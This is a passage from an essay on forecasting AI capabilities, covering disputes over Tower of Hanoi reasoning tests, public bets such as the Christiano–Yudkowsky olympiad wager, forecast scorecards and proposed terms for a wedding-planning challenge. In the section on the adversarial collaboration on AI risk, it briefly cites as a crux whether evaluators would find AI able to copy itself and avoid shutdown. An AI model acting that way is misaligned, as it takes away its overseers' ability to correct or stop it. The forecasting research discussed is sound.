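The first objection was correct, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible puzzles. The second was mostly wrong, because most models failed before nine disks, while Lawsen's corrected estimate put the limit at 12 or 13. According to Shojaee and colleagues, the first mistake in an eight-disk puzzle typically came around move 40 of 255. Lawsen then suggested that models end their answers before reaching the limit, which may explain some short answers but not illegal moves.

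Shojaee and colleagues rejected the third objection because they wanted to test reasoning without tools. That is a fair condition, like asking students to solve an integral by hand. But they also questioned whether a model that can't carry out long sequences of steps could write complex code. Coding agents have since written very large programs, so failure at these puzzles was a poor guide to that ability.

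Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even when they asked for only a few moves at a time, the model began to fail at around eight disks, which is more evidence against the output-limit explanation. It could get 100 pairs across the river in a boat for four, but had far more trouble with four or five pairs in a boat for three, because those puzzles have very few solutions.

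In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on nine types of puzzle. Two newer models, GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, solved about 80% and over 70% of their puzzles, but accuracy still fell sharply at the harder levels. Utsho and colleagues proposed that accuracy should fall gradually if a model really reasons and collapse suddenly if it matches patterns.

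A sudden collapse in accuracy on larger Tower of Hanoi puzzles is weak evidence about whether a model is reasoning, because a small, steady error rate can produce the same pattern. If a model gets each move right with probability p, it completes L moves with probability pᴸ. At 99% per move, it would solve 73% of five-disk puzzles, 28% of seven-disk puzzles and under 1% of nine-disk puzzles.

Voting can almost eliminate such errors. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, made a separate model call for each move of a 20-disk puzzle, and repeated the call until one answer was k votes ahead. If the only alternative to the right answer is a single wrong one, the right answer wins with probability:

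1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

If each call is 99% accurate and an answer needs a lead of three votes to be accepted, the chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves is 34%. A lead of four votes raises it to 99%. The system made every move correctly, but it was a harness built for this kind of task, and someone had already divided the problem into steps.

Voting does not always correct the errors. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) studied a puzzle in which two rows of checkers swap places. Models made most of their mistakes at a few positions, where they repeatedly chose the same wrong move, so voting didn't help. Having the models look several moves ahead did help, and with this method GPT-5.2 solved 80% of puzzles with 17 checkers on each side, which take 323 moves.

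Pushkin and Abbé, who list Apple among their affiliations, wrote that such failures often come from trouble carrying out a plan rather than an inability to make one. The 2025 study had suggested "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning", but the later evidence fits Pushkin and Abbé's narrower claim better.

### Redefining a result

Both sides have changed what a result meant after seeing it:

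| Move | Skeptics | Optimists |
|---|---|---|
| Change the difficulty or the date | ARC Prize's new versions; PlanBench's harder puzzles | Alexander's offer to deBoer of 2036 instead of 2029 |
| Disown the test | The Winograd organizers | Lawsen on Apple's puzzles; OpenAI on the ARC-AGI-3 software |
| Shift from what a system does to how it does it | Marcus on GPT-4o's pictures; Chollet on o3 | Lawsen, who treated a correct program as proof that the reasoning was intact |
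| Count a weaker test as the real one | The essay that drew conclusions about AGI from the Tower of Hanoi | The University of Reading; Alexander's claim that AI had mastered composition |

Some of these moves were justified. Alexander's later date matched the forecasts he published, and Chollet largely accepted OpenAI's complaint about the software. Moves are more suspicious when they always help the person making them, but Kurzweil rejected Goostman's pass even though it favored him.

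One possible rule is that a reservation counts for more if somebody wrote it down before the result. A person who objects in advance can't be choosing the objection to fit the outcome. Here is how the rule does on ten objections from these cases:

| Objection | Before the result? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Hofstadter and Hovy: programs could pass the Winograd test without understanding | Yes | Mostly right, though a general-purpose model also did well |
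| Chollet: ARC might contain shortcuts | Yes | Right: brute force solved 49% of one set |
| Marcus: ten images per prompt is too generous | Yes | Right, but GPT-4o needed only one |
| ARC Prize: saturating ARC-AGI-3 would not prove AGI | Yes | No agreed way to check |
| BERT's critics: it used cue words | No | Right |
| Caplan: GPT-4 had seen the answers | No | Wrong: it did as well on a new exam |
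| Marcus: GPT-4o might have memorized the prompts | No | Probably wrong |
| Chollet: o3 succeeded by searching through programs | No | Unconfirmed |
| Lawsen: some river crossings were impossible | No | Right |
| Lawsen: output limits explained the Tower of Hanoi failures | No | Mostly wrong |

The early objections did better, but the sample is small and not random. Applying the rule strictly would also have excluded two late objections that were correct. Anyone could check those two, one by removing the cue words and the other by proving that a crossing was impossible. Caplan's late objection was useful because it could also be checked, and he tested it and accepted the answer.

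Even an early reservation deserves little credit if the skeptic says of every test that passing it won't prove AGI, because the skeptic then risks nothing. Hofstadter's warning deserves more credit because it was specific enough to be partly wrong. The rule is most useful for deciding how much to trust an objection that nobody has tested yet.

### Forgotten wins and Brooks's predictions

A list of famous challenges makes skeptics look worse than they are, because people write much more about a test when a machine beats it than when another year passes without a winner. Caplan's earlier winning streak and Musk's failed forecast for 2025 are easy to forget. Skeptics benefit from a similar bias when they publicize a model's new mistakes and stop mentioning the ones that developers have fixed.

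Someone who publishes many predictions at once and scores all of them avoids most of this. On January 1, 2018, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and co-founder of iRobot, published a long list of predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel. He gave many of them a "no earlier than" date and has reviewed the list every January.

Brooks has done especially well on self-driving cars. He predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service before 2022, even one restricted by weather and time of day. In June 2022, Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco, at night and in good weather. Musk, by contrast, had predicted in 2019 that there would be a million robotaxis by the end of 2020. Brooks was forecasting when a service would operate on real streets, which depends on regulators, costs and rare accidents as well as on what a car can do in a demonstration.

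His scorecard has weaknesses too. A "no earlier than" prediction can fail only if something happens too soon, so someone who wrote 2100 beside every item would look right for decades. The taxi date was impressive because it was so close. Brooks also scores his own predictions. He predicted that the next big thing in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and later counted ChatGPT and other LLMs as fulfilling this. The date was good, but LLMs are a form of deep learning.

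## Lessons for forecasting what AI will be able to do

Rodney Brooks wrote down what he expected to happen and when. In early 2022 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano did the same, and also wrote down how the result would change his mind. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky had been arguing about how soon and how suddenly very powerful AI would arrive, and they wanted a disagreement that would be settled within a few years. They found one about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for high school students.

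### Decide beforehand what a result would change

In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), Christiano gave an 8% chance that AI would win a gold medal at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano then listed what a gold medal would do to his other beliefs:

- His chance of AI transforming the world by 2040 would rise from 25% to about 40%.
- His chance of a "hard takeoff", an abrupt jump to far more capable AI, would rise from 30% to about 50%.
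- A silver or bronze medal, which he thought about 20% likely, would change neither.

He added that he would learn little about the nature of intelligence even from a gold medal, because he was only testing a hunch about a field he had never worked in. The post has no similar list from Yudkowsky.

Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with 35 points out of 42, according to AI Forecast Ledger, and Christiano agreed that the prediction had come true. Yudkowsky had given this outcome a 16% chance and Christiano 8%, so the likelihood ratio is 2 in Yudkowsky's favor. That would raise an undecided onlooker's confidence in Yudkowsky's view from 50% to 67%. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 92 ÷ 84, or about 1.1, in Christiano's favor.

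The result favored Yudkowsky by only a factor of 2, which is small for such a striking result, because he had not expected it either. Christiano had invited him to publish a higher number and get more credit if he was right, but he left it at 16%. Some readers thought even a factor of 2 was too much, since both men had spent only a few hours on the question, and Christiano largely agreed. The forecasts were a rough proxy for what people wanted to know, which was whose picture of AI was better.

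The written plan was still useful. Christiano had said that he would update less if AI won gold in only some of the years and could not solve the hardest problem, which is what happened. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra notes on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) that the models that won gold in 2025 all failed problem 6. Without the plan, he could easily have argued afterward that only the hardest problem mattered. By the time the result came in, one reader of the original post had already lost track of what the disagreement was about.

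### Check the trend before calling a milestone distant

Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu bet on rapid AI progress against Caplan and Litt, but they began on the other side. In April 2022 a forum post claimed a better than 30% chance that extremely dangerous AI was three to seven years away. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, offered to bet up to $1,000 against that view. At even odds, they would win if no more than one of seven milestones happened before 2026. Barnett later went through the list and explained what he had missed:

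| Milestone | Barnett's later comment |
|---|---|
| Over 80% on every subject in the MMLU exam | The trend pointed to over 90% within a few years |
| A training run using 10³⁰ operations, or $1 billion of hardware at cloud prices | Computing used for training was doubling every six months |
| Over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems needed only routine methods |
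| Over 80% on the hardest APPS programming problems at the first attempt | Wrong programs could pass the benchmark's tests |
| An IMO gold medal | Christiano may have overstated the difficulty |
| A robot that handles the dishes reliably at nearly human speed | He still thought this one was far off |
| Tesla's self-driving software makes less than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Most drivers cover more than that in a lifetime |

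Two people took the bet. Barnett conceded in March 2023, almost three years before the deadline, and Besiroglu conceded that December. In a comment on Manifold, Barnett wrote that his timelines had been too long and that he had not thought carefully about the milestones. He hadn't noticed that he would lose unless progress slowed a lot.

A large number like the hardware milestone's billion dollars can seem further off than it is when computing grows exponentially. Doubling every six months for three and a half years multiplies computing by 2⁷, or 128. At constant prices, that would raise the cost of a training run from $8 million to just over $1 billion.

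Benchmark scores can also mislead forecasters who extend them in a straight line. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, admits in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) that he had not appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. Suppose a score rises from 2% to 4% in six months. Someone who adds two points every six months will expect 18% four years after the first score. If the odds of a right answer double every six months, the score will be about 84% by then.

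But a trend doesn't explain why progress should continue. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls extrapolation without a causal account "mysticism" and recalls a joke chart in The Economist that predicted the first 14-bladed razor. Forecasts can also be too high, as Cotra's for 2025 were on nearly every benchmark she considered. Still, someone who bets against a trend should be able to say what will interrupt it before the deadline. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts in one survey were fairly good on four benchmarks but 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. Some respondents had stressed how hard the test was and ignored how fast scores were rising.

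Barnett and Besiroglu's terms also matched the claim poorly. Their offer for 2030 would have paid them $3,000 if they won and cost them $1,000 if they lost. That is a good bet for anyone who thinks the chance of two or more milestones is below 75%, so they could have expected most of this progress and still made the offer. Someone who gave a 30% chance to imminent danger had no clear reason to accept. Barnett said that doing well on benchmarks was very different from transforming the economy, but losing still led him to move his median date for a radical change in human life from about 2070 to 2047.

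### Composite questions depend on one or two parts

Barnett and Besiroglu would lose the bet if AI reached any two of the seven milestones, so the easiest two would decide it. By contrast, a question that requires every part can't resolve until the slowest part does.

Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) is a widely watched example. It asks when a single system will be able to do four things:

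- Score 90% on a robust version of the Winograd schemas, a test that its own organizers gave up on after AI reached that mark.
- Reach the 75th percentile on the math section of the SAT, a college entrance exam, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data. Hardly anyone can check this for a model trained on much of the internet.
- Pass a Turing test of the kind required for the Loebner Silver Prize. The Loebner contest has not taken place since 2019.
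- Learn the old Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* well enough to explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play.

Leading models already have the abilities that the first two parts measure, so further progress on those parts will not bring the answer closer. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argued that the Turing test was the hardest part because it was the only one with an opponent trying to make the machine fail. On the prediction market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a trader bet against the milestone because of the Atari game and the requirement that one system do everything.

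The median forecast in an earlier copy of the Metaculus question was 2026. The estimate had moved to October 2027 by late October 2025 and to April 2028 by spring 2026, according to a later copy of the page. Both of these later estimates put the milestone about two years away. AI improved greatly between them, so the most likely explanation for the delay is that nobody had run the remaining tests on one system in the required way. A policymaker who saw only the date moving back could conclude that progress had slowed.

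It is safer to report each part separately and agree on how to replace any part that becomes obsolete. Marcus and Brundage's rule of eight tasks out of ten also helps, because one obsolete task can't block the result.

### Look for questions that divide the two sides

Christiano and Yudkowsky found no near-term question that divided them more sharply than the olympiad. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) organized a much longer search for such questions, this time about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes two groups of 11 people. The worried group were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community. The unworried group had nine superforecasters, people with excellent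 records of predicting world events, and two experts.

The unworried group, labeled "skeptics" in the study, doubted that AI would be dangerous but expected it to become highly capable. Their median probability that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 was 90%, compared with 88% in the worried group.

Over eight weeks the participants read background material, argued online and by video, and made forecasts. The median unworried participant spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant 31. Their views barely converged:

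| Group | Chance of catastrophe at the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Worried | 25% | 20% |
| Unworried | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Many participants said their forecasts had changed for reasons other than the arguments. Each group could summarize the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap between them.

The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would resolve by about 2030 and change people's forecasts the most. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. A yes would affect the unworried group, who wanted real demonstrations of danger, and a no would reassure the worried group. But Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to close 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap between the groups, or about 5%.

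A good question may close little of the gap between two people's forecasts partly because the same evidence can move both in the same direction. Suppose a yes answer raised one person's forecast from 20% to 25% and another's from 0.1% to 3%. Both would have learned something important, but the gap between them would have grown from about 20 percentage points to 22. Rosenberg and colleagues also point out that if a single question could remove most of a large disagreement, people would probably disagree less already.

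Neither progress in many AI capabilities nor near-term economic effects were a strong crux, so a machine that won at chess, solved ARC puzzles or proved theorems would probably have done little to bring these two groups together. People arguing about danger need questions about dangerous behavior. In a dispute about capabilities, both sides could privately forecast results on a dozen candidate tasks, then write terms for the one where their forecasts differ most, provided they agree that it bears on the underlying claim.

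### Who has forecast well

Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in October 2026, including his own. Most had been too slow:

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath at the end of 2026 | Todd: 32%, higher than most | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | Todd: 23%, well above average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
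| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, at the end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| When AI will solve a major open problem in mathematics | Over 1,000 AI researchers, in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026, when OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem |

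Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Experts in an earlier FRI tournament also underestimated progress. According to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, in 2022 they expected AI to win an olympiad gold medal in 2030, which was five years too late.

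Company leaders have a worse record if they are held strictly to their dates. AI Forecast Ledger has settled five well-known predictions and marks four as missed, including Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The Ledger covers the most prominent predictions, which are probably bolder than most. Both sets of results fit Todd's rule of thumb that what leaders said would happen in six months usually took between six and 18 months.

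The scenario *AI 2027* also predicted faster progress than occurred, but it was closer than most forecasts. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) assessed their own forecast and estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later revised that estimate to 75%.

The boldest forecaster may still be wrong next time. A period of rapid progress makes anyone who expected it look skilled, just as the decade before 1978 made David Levy look skilled. Sarma and colleagues warn that the field still has few resolved forecasts for checking anyone's record. Forecasters have also done better on economic effects than on capabilities. Todd and most others expected no large change in output or employment by now, and they were right. An older analysis by Open Philanthropy found that Metaculus forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but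 overestimated growth in computing and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators.

Cotra's review of her own predictions shows how hard scoring can be even when the forecaster is honest and nobody has money at stake. In January 2026 she named five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and five harder ones at about 20%. By August she judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had expected, but some were difficult to call:

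- **A paper for a top mathematics or computer science venue.** AI had found important proofs, but people told her that it couldn't explain them well enough to write the paper. She had been thinking mainly about the mathematics, so she counted the prediction as beaten "in spirit".
- **A birthday party for about 20 children's guests.** AI seemed to have every skill needed, but she knew of no documented case. She asked two AI models to help with the scoring, and they disagreed.

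The party also showed a gap in her terms. In January she had written that an exact spending limit seldom matters, because AI usually either can't do a task at any realistic price or can do it very cheaply. In August she thought an AI might be able to organize the party, but only with more setup and expense than a children's party was worth.

Cotra did not automatically raise the probability she gave to more extreme developments, noting that she had chosen tasks partly because they were easy to specify and that such tasks are also easier for AI. This bias affects almost every challenge, since a task needs clear terms before anyone can bet on it. Developers can also train a model more easily when they can tell whether it has succeeded.

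### Specimen terms for a new challenge

One of Cotra's harder tasks was to organize a wedding for 100 guests, which AI clearly had not done by August. Suppose a skeptic claims that AI agents lose track of a long project when people keep changing what they want, and an optimist disagrees. They could turn the wedding into a fairer test with terms like these:

| Clause | Specimen wording | Failure it guards against |
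|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | Each side publishes its chance of a pass, and what it will believe about the claim after a pass and after a failure. | The Winograd organizers reinterpreted their test after machines passed it. |
| Task | The system plans 20 weddings by email. Actors play the couples, guests and vendors, and make at least ten changes to each plan. | Nobody documented an AI planning Cotra's party. |
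| Pass mark | It meets every written requirement in at least as many weddings as the median of ten professional planners given the same cases. | ARC Prize compared human and AI results on ARC-AGI-3 using different measures. |
| Hidden items | The organizers write the cases after the developer submits the system, and keep five in reserve to check for memorization. | Alexander's five prompts were public for three years. |
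| Attempts | The system plans each wedding once. | Alexander's bet counted the best of ten images. |
| Human help | Nobody assists the system after the start, and the organizers publish its logs. | Outsiders couldn't tell how much help AI had in the first First Proof batch. |
| Harness | The system may use general memory features available to any customer, but no software made for this test. The organizers also report a score on a basic harness. | OpenAI and ARC Prize disagreed about the ARC-AGI-3 setup. |
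| Cost | The system may spend no more per wedding than a professional planner charges. | o3's best ARC run cost far more than paying people to solve the puzzles. |
| Judges | Three people whom both sides accept check each plan without knowing who made it. Two named substitutes stand ready. | Caplan agreed to grade the exams in his own bet. |
| Wording | Before the first session, both sides and the judges score five practice plans and write down how they resolved each doubt. | Litt and Besiroglu published different accounts of their bet. |
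| Dates | The organizers run a session every six months through December 2028 and publish every result, including failures. | The Kapor–Kurzweil and Caplan–Barnett bets have no reported session. |
| Stakes | Both sides pay a third party before the first session. | Kozdrowicki had not paid Levy months after losing. |

Twenty weddings would give a reasonably reliable result. Suppose the median planner meets every requirement in 14 of them. If the weddings are independent, a system with a 50% chance of success on each would pass a session 6% of the time, while one with an 80% chance would pass 91% of the time. Repeated sessions give a weak system more chances to pass by luck, so a first pass should count only if the system passes again on new cases.

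If the skeptic gives a pass a 15% chance and the optimist 75%, a pass favors the optimist by 5 to 1 and a failure favors the skeptic by 3.4 to 1, so both have something to lose. They should also state in their forecasts how well they think planning a wedding by email predicts the ability to run one, because the test ends before the wedding day, when someone has to notice problems such as a missing cake.
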